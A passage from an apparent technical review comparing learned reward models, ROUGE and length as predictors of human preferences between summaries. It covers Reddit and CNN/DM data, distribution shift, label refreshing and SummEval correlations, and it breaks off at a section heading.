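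A randomly chosen pair of summaries from the human-feedback model illustrates the difficulty. A veterinary assistant writes that fleas in her area have become resistant to the usual treatments. Only the drug Comfortis has worked, and she worries about its side effects. One summary says that fleas are becoming resistant to most products, including Comfortis. The other says that nothing has worked and that Comfortis is not a long-term solution. Both are fluent and end with her question, but each gets something wrong about the drug, so a labeler has to decide which mistake is worse.

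Difficulty of this kind affects every judge, including people, and lowers the highest agreement rate any predictor could reach. If labelers agree with one another 60.4% of the time, the upper limit derived earlier falls from about 82% to about 73%.

But difficulty alone should shrink ROUGE's lead over chance, not remove it. If ROUGE had kept the same share of its lead as the labelers did, it would have agreed with them on about 53% of pairs, or about 54% if it had kept the same share as the larger reward model. The actual rate, 49.9%, is between one and two standard errors below these values after accounting for the uncertainty in all the figures. This suggests that something else went wrong with ROUGE, but the agreement rates alone can't establish that.

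### Why ROUGE stops working above the quality of the reference

ROUGE measures how close a summary is to the reference, which is useful as long as moving closer makes the summary better. That is usually true when the summary is worse than the reference, but there is no reason for it to be true once the summary is better.

Suppose a post makes four important points and the poster's own summary, which ROUGE uses as the reference, mentions only points 1 and 2. A weak policy writes one summary that covers point 1 and another that covers nothing important. The first is both better and closer to the reference, so ROUGE ranks the pair correctly. A strong policy writes one summary that covers points 1, 2 and 3, and another that covers points 1, 3 and 4. ROUGE will tend to score the first higher because the poster happened to mention point 2, but if readers care more about point 4, that ranking is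 wrong. Over many posts, ROUGE would agree with readers on about half of such pairs.

References also contain mistakes that a good summary avoids. In one post, an 18-year-old asks whether a girl he has been seeing thinks of them as a couple. He mentions that she turned her cheek when he tried to kiss her. His own summary, which is the reference, says that their feelings "were obviously mutual", and it received 4 out of 7 for accuracy. The 6.7B human-feedback model's summary says that she doesn't seem interested in a conventional relationship, and it received 7 out of 7 on every quality. Repeating the poster's mistake would raise a summary's ROUGE score.

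The average scores of whole policies fit this explanation. Labelers preferred the 1.3B human-feedback model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size, so of the two, only the human-feedback model had surpassed the references. Yet the human-feedback models had slightly lower ROUGE scores at temperature 0, the setting the researchers used for their main human evaluations, so choosing a summariser by ROUGE would have meant picking one that people liked less.

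At higher temperatures the order reversed, and the human-feedback models had the higher ROUGE scores. This is probably because random sampling introduces more errors into the supervised models' summaries, and ROUGE still detects errors that move a summary far from the reference. If so, ROUGE would be a reasonable check for a badly broken summariser but a poor guide to which of two good ones is better.

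A small part of ROUGE's drop in agreement with labelers came from length. ROUGE scored the longer summary higher in 60% of the supervised model's pairs, which helped it agree with labelers, but in only 50% of the human-feedback model's pairs. The human-feedback models write summaries longer than the references, so extra words may add as many mismatches as matches. If length were the only connection between ROUGE and labelers' choices, this change would account for about 1.4 of the 7 points lost.

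### The reward model had already learned from similar summaries

The reward model does not use a reference, so it avoids the problem of summaries becoming better than the reference, but it is still vulnerable to distribution shift. The 62.3% figure is not a clean test of that vulnerability, because the final reward models had already been trained on many summaries from earlier reinforcement-learning policies.

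In the researchers' list of training data, about 14,700 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons included at least one summary from an earlier reinforcement-learning policy. In 8,665 of those, both summaries came from the same policy, the kind of pair used in the test.

Training had also moved the earlier policies about as far as it moved the tested one. Researchers measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two policies give every summary the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The tested policy had a KL divergence of 14 from its supervised starting point. Almost all of the 8,665 pairs came from two policies with divergences of 9.4 and 19.0. Those policies were smaller, with 1.3 billion parameters, and had trained on an earlier reward model, but their summaries would have exposed the final reward models to much of what reinforcement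 learning does to a summariser's output.

The test also put the larger reward model at a disadvantage, because the tested policy had been trained to write summaries that this model scores highly, including any that it scores too highly. Enough training of this kind leads to over-optimisation. However, the 1.3B reward model was not used to train that policy and still lost more accuracy. This suggests that the difficulty of the pairs mattered more than the policy's exploitation of one model's errors, though the two reward models were trained on the same comparisons and probably share some errors.

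### What happens when the summaries are unfamiliar

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested distribution shift more directly. They took a public reward model trained on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons and translated posts, summaries or both into French, German and Spanish. They then checked how often the model still gave the higher score to the summary that labelers had preferred in English.

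They also measured calibration, which is how well the model's predicted probabilities match its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs for which it gives its choice an 80% probability. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted pairs into ten groups by predicted probability and averaged the gaps between each group's average probability and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.

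| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 |

Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the posts lowered it by only 2.0. When a summariser is trained, its summaries change and the posts stay the same, so the reward model faces the kind of change that reduced its accuracy more. Its predicted probabilities were also off by 14.5 points on average, even in English, so a predicted 73% chance that people will prefer a summary should not be taken literally.

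In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than the reward model's confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many, its confidence fell too, and it was better calibrated than on the original text. Translated summaries behaved like summaries with about 15% of their words changed. If a new policy's fluent summaries are also a mild distribution shift, they would fall in the range where the reward model is most overconfident.

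Neither experiment used summaries from an improved policy. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to machine translation, which can blur the difference that made a labeler prefer one English summary. LeVine and colleagues did not claim that random word changes resemble any shift found in practice.

In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at different stages of a policy's reinforcement learning and recorded the difference between the reward model's two scores. The differences shrank as training went on, and by the end most were close to zero. The researchers concluded that the reward model was losing its ability to tell responses apart.

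However, smaller score differences do not necessarily mean that the reward model is less accurate, since it should give two equally good summaries almost equal scores. In the same paper, reinforcement learning made the policy's responses much less varied. On the summarisation task, the measure of similarity between responses rose from 0.06 to 0.36. That alone would bring the scores closer together. Telling whether the reward model was failing or the summaries had become more similar would have required comparing the scores with human choices at each stage.

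There is also a theoretical reason to expect accuracy to fall. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that no reward model can represent human preferences perfectly. Training therefore produces the reward model that makes the smallest errors on the training summaries. As the policy changes, a different reward model would usually make the smallest errors on the new summaries. More comparisons of old summaries cannot correct this mismatch, because they only bring the trained model closer to the one that is best for old summaries.

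In a toy task with a known reward, the learned reward model was accurate at first, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed. The policy's true reward rose and then began to fall.

How much agreement is lost depends on the task. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model judged a small policy's answers on tasks with an answer key. Over 100 training steps, the judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, and correct answers remained easy to separate from wrong ones. This shows that a score can stay reliable while the policy it trains changes, at least over a short run. The result may not carry over to summarisation, because a summary has no answer key and two different summaries can both be acceptable.

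### Whether new labels restore accuracy

The direct remedy is to ask people to compare the new policy's summaries and retrain the reward model on their choices. This should restore accuracy lost to distribution shift, since the reward model would again be trained on the kind of summary it has to score. If agreement fell because the summaries have become harder to tell apart, retraining cannot restore it.

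Stiennon and colleagues followed this procedure, collecting labels on summaries from successive policies and training each new reward model on all the labels so far. Their final reward model was roughly on par with labelers, as one would expect if refreshing the reward model works. However, their agreement tables include only the final reward models. A stronger test would compare an older and a newer reward model on the same pairs of summaries from the human-feedback model.

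Several groups have tried to avoid the cost of new labels. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons so that those most typical of the current policy count for more. A comparison's weight is the probability that the current policy would write both summaries, divided by the probability that the original policy would. If each summary has become twice as likely, the comparison counts four times as much.

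With a 1-billion-parameter policy, Ackermann and colleagues' method raised the share of Reddit summaries that beat the reference from 62.9% under ordinary reinforcement learning to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model rather than by people. But the reweighting may not account for most of the gain. The method also changes the penalty that normally keeps the policy close to its starting point, so that the policy stays close to its most recent version instead. In a separate run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. In their language experiments, they also raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep them stable, which turns even a million-to-one ratio into about 1.01.

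Dou and colleagues update the reward model using new responses without labels. Each step adjusts the model to spread its scores for the new responses further apart. It then computes an update for the adjusted model from the old comparisons and applies it to the original model. People compared the resulting summaries with those of a supervised model on 100 posts. The new policy won 54% of comparisons after one round of training, 77% after four and 69% after five.

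The policy clearly improved, but this does not show that the reward model regained its accuracy on new summaries. Doubling every score would double the differences between scores without changing which summary wins. The retrained reward models were about as accurate as the original on held-out comparisons, but those comparisons came from the old preference data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) likewise reports better policies when the reward model adapts to their current responses without new preference labels, but this too is only indirect evidence about agreement with people.

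Labels made by the scorer itself seem to be a poor substitute for human ones, because they give it no information about where it is wrong. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studied this with systems that generate images and score their own output. When the scorer was fixed, its Spearman correlation with an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. The researchers then retrained the scorer at the start of each new round on fresh images it had labelled itself. Agreement recovered to 0.50 after the first update but only to 0.19 after the fourth, and it fell again within every round.

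Ackermann and colleagues found something similar for summaries. One of the methods they compared with their own retrains the reward model on machine-labelled output from the current policy. It did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning with both summarisation policies they tried it on, although results for one policy varied widely between runs.

Companies with enough users can keep collecting human labels. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 generations of a model for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, annotators compared responses to recent conversations, and the team retrained its reward models before training the next chat model. The team also filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward models would not rely on those features. Seven of the eight versions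 released to the public increased user engagement. These trials can't isolate the effect of fresh labels, because each cycle also changed the chat model's other training data. They also measured engagement, which is not the same as quality.

New labels also become less informative as a summariser improves. If agreement between labelers really fell from 70.8% to 60.4%, the average squared lead of the more popular summary halved, from 0.416 to 0.208. The number of labels needed to identify the more popular summary with a given confidence is roughly inversely proportional to the squared lead, so a typical pair would need about twice as many.

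## Reward models trained on Reddit and tested on news

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models only on comparisons of Reddit summaries, but also tested them on summaries of CNN/DM news articles. The larger model agreed with a labeler on 66.5% of pairs, about as often as a second labeler did, while ROUGE agreed on 55.2%. Always picking the summary with more characters would have matched the labeler's choice on 62.4% of pairs, which is nearly two thirds of the way from ROUGE's score to the reward model's.

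### Agreement on pairs of news summaries

Both summaries in each pair came from a 6.7B supervised model trained to imitate CNN/DM reference summaries. The researchers sampled them at a temperature of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for Reddit. The lower temperature makes two summaries of the same article more alike. The table shows percentage agreement with one labeler, with standard errors, and repeats the figures for the 6.7B Reddit supervised model.

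| Compared with one labeler | News summaries | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Several other labelers combined | 74.5 ± 6.8 | 73.1 ± 2.9 |
| Another labeler | 66.9 ± 4.3 | 70.8 ± 2.6 |
| 6.7B reward model | 66.5 ± 1.3 | 69.7 ± 1.1 |
| 1.3B reward model | 64.8 ± 1.4 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |
| Length | 62.4 ± 1.4 | 56.9 ± 0.6 |
| ROUGE | 55.2 ± 1.4 | 56.9 ± 0.6 |
| Copying | 49.6 ± 1.4 | 56.4 ± 0.6 |
| Log probability, 6.7B supervised model | 47.6 ± 1.4 | 54.3 ± 1.2 |
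| Log probability, 1.3B supervised model | 45.7 ± 1.4 | 54.5 ± 1.2 |

The paper gives two different news figures for the smaller reward model: 64.8% in the appendix table and 62.4% in the main text. The table lists 62.4% as the figure for length, and the main text and table agree on the larger model, so most likely someone copied the number from the wrong column, though nothing in the paper confirms this. The smaller model would be no better than length at 62.4%, and even at 64.8% its lead is little more than one standard error.

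The larger reward model scored 3.2 points lower on news than on Reddit, keeping 84% of its lead over guessing. Labelers' agreement with each other fell by a similar amount, 3.9 points, so the news pairs may have been harder to judge. However, the estimate of labelers' agreement on news is imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 58% to 76%, so the reward model could be clearly worse than a second labeler on news, or somewhat better.

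A limit on how much of each article they could read may have held the reward models back. The Reddit-trained summarisers took in at most 512 tokens, and the researchers cut longer articles to fit, while the news-trained model could read 1,999. If the reward models had the same limit as the Reddit summarisers they were built from, they could not have checked a detail from late in an article and might have treated it as invented.

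The second is that the researchers wanted slightly different things from a news summary. They told labelers to care less about how smoothly the sentences ran, because the reference summaries began as bullet points. They also told them to care less about whether the summary matched the writer's intent, which matters a lot when the writer is asking Reddit for advice. A reward model trained under the Reddit instructions could not reflect either change.

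Log probability did worse than guessing on news. Its bias towards short text is enough to explain this, since always picking the shorter summary would agree with people about 47% of the time. The same bias is enough to explain its result on the human-feedback model's Reddit summaries.

### How much of the transfer is a preference for length

Length predicted labelers' choices better on news than on Reddit, probably because it varied more on news. The Reddit models had learned from references of 24 to 48 tokens. The news model's summaries averaged 300 characters, with a standard deviation of 103, and labelers' overall rating on a 1-to-7 scale was 0.37 higher for each extra 100 characters. A longer summary can cover more of the article, and summarisers rated highly for coverage also tended to be rated highly overall, so labelers who chose the longer summary were not necessarily making a mistake.

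The reward model did not simply follow length on news. The two favored the same summary in 64.7% of pairs, and when they differed, labelers agreed with the reward model about 56% of the time. This figure can be derived from the reward model's overall agreement with labelers, which is 4.1 percentage points higher than length's. In the 35.3% of pairs where the two differed, the labeler's choice must match exactly one of them, so the reward model alone matched the labeler on 19.7% of all pairs and length alone on 15.6%. Dividing 19.7 by 35.3 gives 56%.

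The same calculation for Reddit gives a very different result. Stiennon and colleagues did not publish this breakdown, but it follows from their agreement rates if they measured every rate on the same pairs.

| 6.7B reward model and length | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which both prefer the same summary | 60% | 65% |
| Labeler agrees, when both prefer the same summary | 72% | 72% |
| Labeler agrees with the reward model, when they conflict | 66% | 56% |

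The reward model was as reliable on news as on Reddit when it preferred the longer summary, but when it preferred the shorter one, its reliability fell by ten points to 56%, only slightly better than chance. The standard errors imply that the news test had roughly 1,250 pairs, which would make the 56% uncertain by about 2.4 points and the ten-point fall more than three standard errors. For the smaller reward model, the same figure fell from 63% to 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

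The reward model was measuring more than length. If a preference for length were all it shared with labelers, they would have agreed on about 54% of news pairs (0.647 × 0.624 + 0.353 × 0.376), but they agreed on 66.5%. The model must also have been responding to something else that people care about, and the longer summary must often have had it. Coverage is an obvious candidate, because a model that had learned to recognise the main points of a text would usually score longer summaries higher even without a bias towards length.

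The agreement rates don't show whether the reward model detects coverage or partly rewards length itself. Testing it on pairs of summaries of equal length would help separate the two. The model probably does both, since tests with edited summaries show that it favours longer text more than people do.

Some indirect evidence comes from summaries written by a model that the reward model helped to train. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7B human-feedback model, trained only on Reddit posts, wrote news summaries that labelers rated 5.25 on average, compared with 4.41 for the Reddit supervised model it started from. The human-feedback model's summaries were also longer, at 175 characters against 127. The extra length accounts for between 0.18 and 0.42 of the 0.84-point improvement, depending on which model's ratings one uses to estimate the effect of length. At least half of the gain therefore seems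 to have come from something other than length, though the reward model never scored a news summary during that training.

When ROUGE and length predicted different preferences between news summaries, labelers chose the summary ROUGE scored higher only 41% of the time, compared with 50% on Reddit. Length was therefore the better predictor for news when the two disagreed.

### A small sample in which ROUGE does well

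One result favours ROUGE. On the few news pairs where at least three labelers made a choice, ROUGE matched their combined choice 75.0% of the time (± 6.7), not far below the larger reward model's 80.0% (± 6.1) and the smaller one's 82.5% (± 5.9). Length matched it only 57.5% of the time (± 7.7).

These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests that the sample had 40 pairs. If so, ROUGE matched the combined choice on 30 pairs, and the larger reward model matched it on 32. A difference of two pairs is too small to show whether either score is better.

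ROUGE's 75.0% also fits poorly with the much larger set of single labels. An individual labeler matched the combined choice of others 74.5% of the time. If labelers' departures from the combined choice are unrelated to ROUGE, then ROUGE should match a single labeler on about 0.75 × 0.745 + 0.25 × 0.255, or 62%, of pairs, but it matched on 55.2%. The same calculation gives 65% for the larger reward model, close to the actual 66.5%, and 54% for length, well below the actual 62.4%.

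ROUGE seems to have predicted unusually well on the 40 pairs, and length unusually badly. Chance could produce both discrepancies, as each is only about two standard errors. In an even smaller sample of this type, from the human-feedback model's Reddit summaries, ROUGE agreed with the combined choice 35% of the time, but that figure is also too uncertain to rely on. The news sample does support the weaker claim that the reward models predicted the combined choice much better than guessing, by about five standard errors.

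### Why news highlights make poor references

ROUGE's weakness on CNN/DM is partly due to the references. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to rate both the references and lead-3, a summary made by copying the first three sentences of the article. Labelers gave lead-3 an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the references 5.54.

Lead-3 summaries averaged 475 characters, about 50% more than the references' 314, and longer summaries received higher ratings for coverage. The researchers therefore estimated how lead-3 would have scored at the references' length. Among lead-3 summaries, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.34 points higher, so removing 161 characters should lower the rating by about 0.55 points, to 5.68, still slightly above the references' 5.54.

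The size of the remaining gap depends on which summaries are adjusted for length. Among the references, an extra 100 characters was associated with a score only 0.14 higher. At that rate, references of 475 characters would score about 5.77, well below lead-3's 6.23. Either way, lead-3, which copies the opening of the article, did at least as well as the references that ROUGE compares summaries with.

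Labelers also preferred copied sentences in the earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, and the researchers blamed the labelers. In the new study, labelers rated lead-3 at least 3 points above the reference in 20 of 143 cases, and rated the reference at least 3 points above lead-3 in 7. This time, the researchers read the labelers' explanations for the 20 cases and thought the explanations made sense.

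Two faults explained most of these cases:

- 13 of the 20 references left out a key point of the article. The news sites often wrote their highlights for someone who had already seen the headline, but CNN/DM does not include headlines.
- 10 of the 20 contained information that was not in the article. A labeler who has only the article can't tell such a fact from an invention.

Since these counts add up to more than 20, at least three references had both faults. Excluding the 20 cases would have raised the references' score by about half a point relative to lead-3, so a minority of very bad references accounted for much of their low score. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that it may be a mistake to treat the highlights as reference summaries at all.

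A randomly chosen article from their published examples illustrates the first fault. A Dutch technology firm had hired two pole-dancing robots to attract people to an event in London. The reference summary says that the robots have CCTV cameras for heads and that an artist built them from old car parts for a show, but it omits the firm, the event and the dancing. The table compares labelers' overall ratings of four summaries with the summaries' ROUGE-1 scores (F1, without stemming), which are not in the paper but were calculated with the formulas given earlier.

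| Summary of the robot article | Rating out of 7 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3 | 1.00 |
| 6.7B supervised model trained on news | 4 | 0.63 |
| 6.7B human-feedback model trained on Reddit | 5 | 0.05 |
| Lead-3 | 7 | 0.15 |

The news model had learned to write like the highlights. Its summary also describes the car parts and the artist's show without mentioning the firm, so it gets a high ROUGE score. The human-feedback model's one-sentence summary reports the actual news but shares only one word with the reference, "robots".

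ROUGE does not usually reverse the order of people's preferences so completely. The average reference was still better than the average summary from the supervised news model, which labelers rated 5.40, so moving closer to the reference will often have been an improvement. ROUGE also correctly ranked the human-feedback models above the Reddit supervised models on news. But it scored the news-trained models far above the human-feedback models, while labelers rated the 6.7B versions only slightly differently (5.40 and 5.25). Much of the gap in ROUGE presumably reflects how well each model had learned the style and length of the highlights.

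### Later tests on the same two datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, repeated the Reddit-to-news test with a newer language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They trained on the Reddit comparisons and tested on the same project's comparisons of CNN and Daily Mail summaries. They wanted to compare an ordinary reward model with the score implied by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's implied score for a summary depends on how much more probable training has made that summary.

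The ordinary reward model was more accurate on both sets of news summaries. Lin and colleagues plotted these accuracies but did not list them, and they did not include ROUGE, length or a second labeler. Their experiment therefore supports using a separate reward model on unfamiliar text, but it does not show how much of the transfer is due to length.

The same pattern appeared with models trained on chat and instruction data and tested on other datasets. The ordinary reward model beat DPO's score in 52% of experiments on new examples similar to the training data, and in more than 90% on unfamiliar datasets.

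*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) also used Reddit and CNN/DM, but tested policies instead of scores. Llama-3.1-8B was first trained to imitate Reddit summaries. On news, its summaries then beat the reference 36% of the time, which rose to 59% after reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the Reddit comparisons. The same procedure raised OLMo-3-7B only from 39% to 43%. How much a Reddit reward model helps on news evidently depends a lot on the policy it trains.

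Another language model, GPT-5-nano, judged these comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues checked it against human judgments on question answering, where it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They did not check it on summaries. Beating a CNN/DM reference is also not a high standard, as the lead-3 results showed.

The researchers' most successful remedy was to create artificial preferences for news. They had a larger model summarize each article and labelled its summary as better than the reference highlights, without collecting human judgments. Training Llama to imitate these summaries raised its win rate on news to 83%. The researchers assumed that a large model writes better summaries than the highlights, which is plausible given the highlights' faults, but the win rate relies on the same assumption. The policies also became less varied, often giving nearly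 the same answer each time.

In Gooding and Mansoor's tests, reward models that improved on Reddit generally improved on news too. They compared their Reddit-trained reward models with expert ratings that Fabbri and Kryściński (2020) collected in *SummEval*, which cover CNN/DM summaries written by models trained on news. They tested two versions of each reward model, an early one and the one most accurate on Reddit pairs. For three of their four training sets, the more accurate version matched or beat the early one on all four qualities that the experts rated.

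The exception was the model trained on the pairs labelers disagreed on most. On every quality, its most accurate version correlated less with the news ratings than its early version did. For fluency, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.27. Learning more from disputed Reddit pairs seems to have taught the model things that did not apply to news.

### Larger changes of text, task and language

News articles are a fairly easy test for reward models trained on Reddit posts, since the task is still summarization and the texts are still in everyday English. Reward models transfer less well when the task changes. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma reward models on three collections of preferences about chatbot answers and tested them on comparisons of Reddit summaries.

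| Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human choices | 74.1% | 58.7% |
| HH-RLHF, human choices | 70.4% | 55.2% |
| UltraFeedback, choices by GPT-4 | 77.7% | 62.5% |

All three lost about 15 points. For the two trained on human choices, that was most of their lead over guessing. ROUGE's 57% on pairs from the Reddit supervised models is in the same range as the reduced scores. The pairs were different, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a reward model trained on a different task may be no better than counting shared words.

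*Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) describes training scorers on some summarisation datasets and testing them on others. Performance dropped even between two news datasets, CNN/DM and XSum (BBC articles with one-sentence summaries), and the researchers attributed this to distribution shift. They had more confidence in a method in which annotators break the reference summary into short statements of fact and a trained model checks whether each fact appears in the candidate summary. This method held up well enough on new datasets that they recommended it wherever such statements exist. ROUGE needs no training, but it was not the best choice in most of their comparisons.

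Specialist text is even harder to score automatically. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a comparison of automatic scores that check a summary's facts, either by answering questions about it or by testing whether one text logically follows from another. Their Spearman correlations with human judgement were between 0.45 and 0.59 on news but between −0.03 and 0.11 on biomedical text, where they were essentially useless. These scorers are not reward models in the sense used here, but the result suggests that success on news may not extend to other kinds of text. Most datasets used to check automatic scores consist of news, so researchers could easily miss such a failure.

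The closest evidence for other languages is the experiment by LeVine and colleagues, in which machine-translating both the posts and the summaries lowered a reward model's accuracy by about eight points. *SEAHORSE* (2023), a multilingual dataset of summaries with human ratings on six questions, would allow a cleaner test because people rated each summary in the language in which they read it.

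## Correlation with human ratings of news summaries

When people rated 2,500 news summaries one at a time, a learned reward model's scores had a summary-level Spearman correlation of 0.505 with their ratings, compared with 0.290 for ROUGE-1. ROUGE is better at ranking summarisers than individual summaries, but it becomes unreliable when the summarisers are close in quality. For summaries written by large language models, ROUGE's correlation with human ratings of individual summaries is weak at best.

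### A reward model trained on ratings

Böhm and colleagues used ratings that another team had collected for 500 randomly chosen CNN/DM articles. Each article had a reference summary and four summaries from neural summarisers. Five crowd workers gave each summary −1, 0 or 1 for overall quality, and the researchers averaged the five scores.

Their best reward model used BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, to turn the article and the summary into lists of numbers. A small network then turned those numbers into a score. The researchers trained only the small network on the ratings, because 2,500 ratings were too few to retrain BERT. They split the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn, using the other four for training and tuning (five-fold cross-validation).

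They also counted how often each score identified the "good" summaries, meaning those with an average rating of at least 0.5 and among the top two for their article. Precision is the share of summaries selected using a score that were good, and recall is the share of good summaries that were selected.

| Score | Spearman | Pearson | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 39.2% | 42.8% |
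| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 0.278 | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 | 0.297 | 39.0% | 42.6% |
| BERT similarity to the reference | 0.312 | 0.335 | 44.0% | 48.4% |
| Learned reward with BERT | 0.505 | 0.531 | 55.6% | 60.8% |

Of the summaries that ROUGE picked as good, 39% were good. Random picks would be right at most 40% of the time if no article had more than two good summaries. The paper does not give the number of good summaries, so it is unclear how much better than guessing ROUGE did, if at all.

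If scores and ratings are jointly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.505 means that they put about 70% of summary pairs in the same order, and a correlation of 0.290 means that they do so for about 60%. Both rates are close to those that Stiennon and colleagues found on Reddit summaries.

The learned reward needed both BERT and training on the human ratings. Using BERT to compare a summary with the reference, without training on the ratings, gave a correlation of only 0.312. Two networks of the same general design, trained on the ratings but with weaker text encoders, reached 0.318 and 0.354, not much better than ROUGE. An older method that learned from human judgements using hand-designed features reached about 0.18, well below ROUGE.

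Böhm and colleagues were trying to build a good reward, which mainly has to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones and can be specific to one task. They distinguish this from a good evaluation metric, which has to rank summaries of all quality levels and work on different kinds of text. Their results support using the learned score as a reward for CNN/DM, and they left a general metric to future work.

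### What the test leaves open

The test summaries came from the same four systems as the training summaries. If the workers usually preferred one system, the reward model could have learned to predict ratings from that system's style rather than from the quality of each summary. The paper does not give average ratings for the four systems, so readers can't tell how much this helped. Training on three systems and testing on the fourth would have been a harder test.

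The paper also does not say whether all five summaries of an article went into the same part of the data. They probably did, because the rule for good summaries requires comparing all five. If they were split up, the model could have trained on some summaries of an article and been tested on the rest.

The references create a more serious uncertainty. A reference compared with itself has a ROUGE score of 1, so ROUGE always ranks it first, whatever its quality. In the four of each article's ten pairs that include the reference, ROUGE therefore always predicts that people prefer the reference.

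How much this matters depends on how often people did prefer it. Suppose that ROUGE agreed with the ratings on 60% of all pairs.

- If people preferred the reference in half of its pairs, ROUGE must have been right on 67% of the pairs between two machine-written summaries (0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.60).
- If people preferred the reference in three quarters of its pairs, ROUGE was right on only 50% of the others (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.60).

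The same overall result could therefore mean that ROUGE evaluates machine-written summaries fairly well or no better than chance. Böhm and colleagues do not explain how they treated the references when scoring them with ROUGE. The learned reward does not have this problem because its input does not identify which summary is the reference. Böhm and colleagues did remove common words and stem the rest before computing ROUGE, which raised its correlation with the ratings.

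The evidence for the learned reward includes both these correlations and people's preference for summaries from systems trained on it over those from systems trained on ROUGE.

### ROUGE as a way to rank summarisers

In its defence, ROUGE was mainly useful for ranking summarisers over many texts, and Böhm and colleagues accept that it does this reliably.

*SummEval*, Fabbri and Kryściński's collection of ratings, allows a direct test on news. Three experts and five crowd workers rated summaries by 16 systems of 100 CNN/DM articles from 1 to 5. They gave separate ratings for coherence (whether the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency, and relevance (whether the summary selects the important content). Conditions were unusually good for ROUGE because each article had 11 reference summaries instead of one.

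The table gives system-level Kendall correlations with the experts' ratings. The 16 systems form 120 pairs, so a correlation of 0.50 means that the score puts about 90 of them in the same order as the experts' ratings do.

| Score | Consistency | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
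| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| CHRF | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Length | 0.43 | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

ROUGE-3 counts shared sequences of three words, and CHRF counts shared sequences of characters. BERTScore uses BERT to match each word in the summary with the reference word closest in meaning. The last row measures copying from the article. It is the length of the copied passage that each summary word belongs to, averaged over all the words in the summary.

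ROUGE-1 orders about 76% of system pairs the same way human ratings do for consistency and 71% for relevance, but only 63% for coherence, which makes it useful but far from reliable for ranking systems. Accuracy also depends heavily on the variant. For consistency, ROUGE-L, which researchers often report, orders only 57% of pairs correctly, while the rarely used ROUGE-3 orders 85% correctly.

ROUGE's high correlation with consistency is surprising because ROUGE is calculated without the article. Copying is a likely explanation. Systems that copied longer passages had fewer factual errors, and the copying measure, which uses no references, tracked consistency better than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 did. A summary that copies whole phrases from the article will also tend to share longer word sequences with one of 11 references. If this overlap explains ROUGE's correlation with consistency, the correlation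 should be weaker among systems that all paraphrase.

A single correlation with "quality" can mislead. BERTScore, for example, had one of the highest correlations with relevance, at 0.43, but almost none with consistency. Someone who chose a summariser by BERTScore would probably get one that covers the right topics but might state facts incorrectly.

The results also depend on who rates the summaries. One reference summary in *SummEval*, for an article about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends with a prompt to click for the latest Manchester United news. The experts gave it 2.3 for relevance and 2.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 4.4 and 3.6. For three machine-written summaries of another article, the experts' consistency scores ranged from 2.0 to 5.0, but the crowd workers' scores ranged only from 3.2 to 3.8. Böhm and colleagues relied on crowd workers, so their reward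 model may have learned to predict less discriminating judgements.

### Summarisers that are close in quality

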